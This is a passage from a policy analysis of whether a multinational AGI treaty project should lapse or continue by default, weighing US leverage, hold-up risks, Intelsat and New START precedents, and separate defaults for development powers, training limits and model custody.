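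A renewal date would also allow some members to demand concessions from others that had already invested heavily. Forethought expects the largest training runs to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The eight smaller founders would together contribute $150 billion to such a run if founders paid in proportion to their equity. If the project ended, the United States would have half of the data centres on its territory, while some of the others might have very little, so it could ask for a great deal in return for renewing.

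Forethought's draft gives the organisation ownership of the AI models but has no clause on who would keep them if it closed. Intelsat's members could price a satellite and pay a departing member for its share. A payment doesn't solve the problem for an AI model, because a member can take the money and keep a copy.

### Arguments for lapsing by default

The main argument for an end date is that an open-ended body could make one country's advantage permanent. Forethought acknowledges that its plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI", and considers this part of what it would take to get the United States to join. It also wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. These aims conflict if the interim terms continue whenever talks fail, because the United States could then keep its 52% by refusing every alternative. Intelsat's members got out of a similar position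 only because the Americans agreed.

An end date would give the other founders some leverage over the definitive terms, but they might not gain much, because the United States would still have half of the computing power and most of the leading AI companies if the body lapsed. The United States has a strong position under either default, which is why the voting rule and the physical controls matter so much to the others.

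Limits on AI could also outlast the danger. Finke points out that somebody might work to keep them in force after safe development had become possible, and that some conditions for ending them would make this easy. Scher and colleagues, for example, suggest that one condition might be the creation of a global AI project. Finke notes that if the limits could not end until a particular state took part in that project, that state would have considerable influence over whether they ended. It could keep the limits in force without casting a vote, by staying out of the project.

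Finke adds that governments change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. A government that can't leave a treaty lawfully may decide to break it, and without technical controls, little may stop it except the damage to its reputation. An end date can also persuade a hesitant government to sign, like the lukewarm member in Dziuda and Loeper's model.

Recent experience with arms control is not encouraging for either side. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to it in January 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation while the limits were still legally in force, and Finke records that the treaty has now expired, which ended the limits.

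### Would separate defaults help?

Most of the arguments for continuing concern the limits on training and the safekeeping of models, while the fear of entrenched control is mainly about the power to build and use AGI. A treaty could give these parts different defaults:

| Part of the mandate | Default | If members are deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Power to train and deploy new models | Ends unless members renew it | Joint development stops |
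| Limits on training elsewhere, including inspections | Continue until members lift them | Nobody may train above the limit |
| Custody of existing models | Continues under a caretaker that may store them but not use them | The models stay locked |

Suppose the United States refuses to renew Forethought's project because it wants to go on alone. If one sunset clause covered everything, the limits on training outside the project would end with the project, and the United States could start its own training at once. If the project and the limits had separate defaults, the limits would still bind the United States, so it would gain much less by refusing. The threat of a race would no longer help it in the negotiations over renewal.

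This only works if the United States can't simply leave. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, which might make leaving unlawful under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention. But half the data centres would be in the United States, and a government determined to continue might ignore the treaty. The other founders would need working kill switches or split keys to enforce the limits.

Four founders could still refuse to renew the development powers until they got something in return. This hold-up would be milder because they would not be threatening a race, though everyone, including the four, would lose while the project stood idle. A longer first term would make opportunities for hold-up less frequent.

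The greatest weakness is that the limits could become permanent by accident. If members failed to renew the project and then disagreed about lifting the limits, nobody could build AGI, perhaps long after it had become safe. Scher and colleagues would probably prefer that to a race, but a country hoping to share the benefits of AGI would not, and it might refuse to sign if it foresaw this outcome.

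Intelsat's rules offer a partial answer. Its board could overrule the largest member if all but three governors agreed. With nine founders, that would be six, the same number as in Forethought's founders' test. If the treaty dropped the weighted vote for this one decision, six founders could lift the limits even if the United States objected, though any four could still keep them. However, six governments might also lift the limits too soon. A higher threshold would guard against that, but if eight of the nine had to agree, any two could keep the limits.

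The three parts would also be hard to separate. Researchers may need to train a model further to make it safer, which looks like development. If the caretaker could only store models, a hospital or power company that relied on one would lose it, so the treaty would have to say whether services already running could continue. If members settled disputes over such cases by vote, the same governments could block again.

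Inspections should have the same default as the limits they check, or one veto could end the monitoring, as it did for North Korea. The caretaker would need a similar guarantee, with money set aside in advance for guards, staff and electricity. Otherwise a member that could not vote to release the models could refuse to pay to keep them secure.
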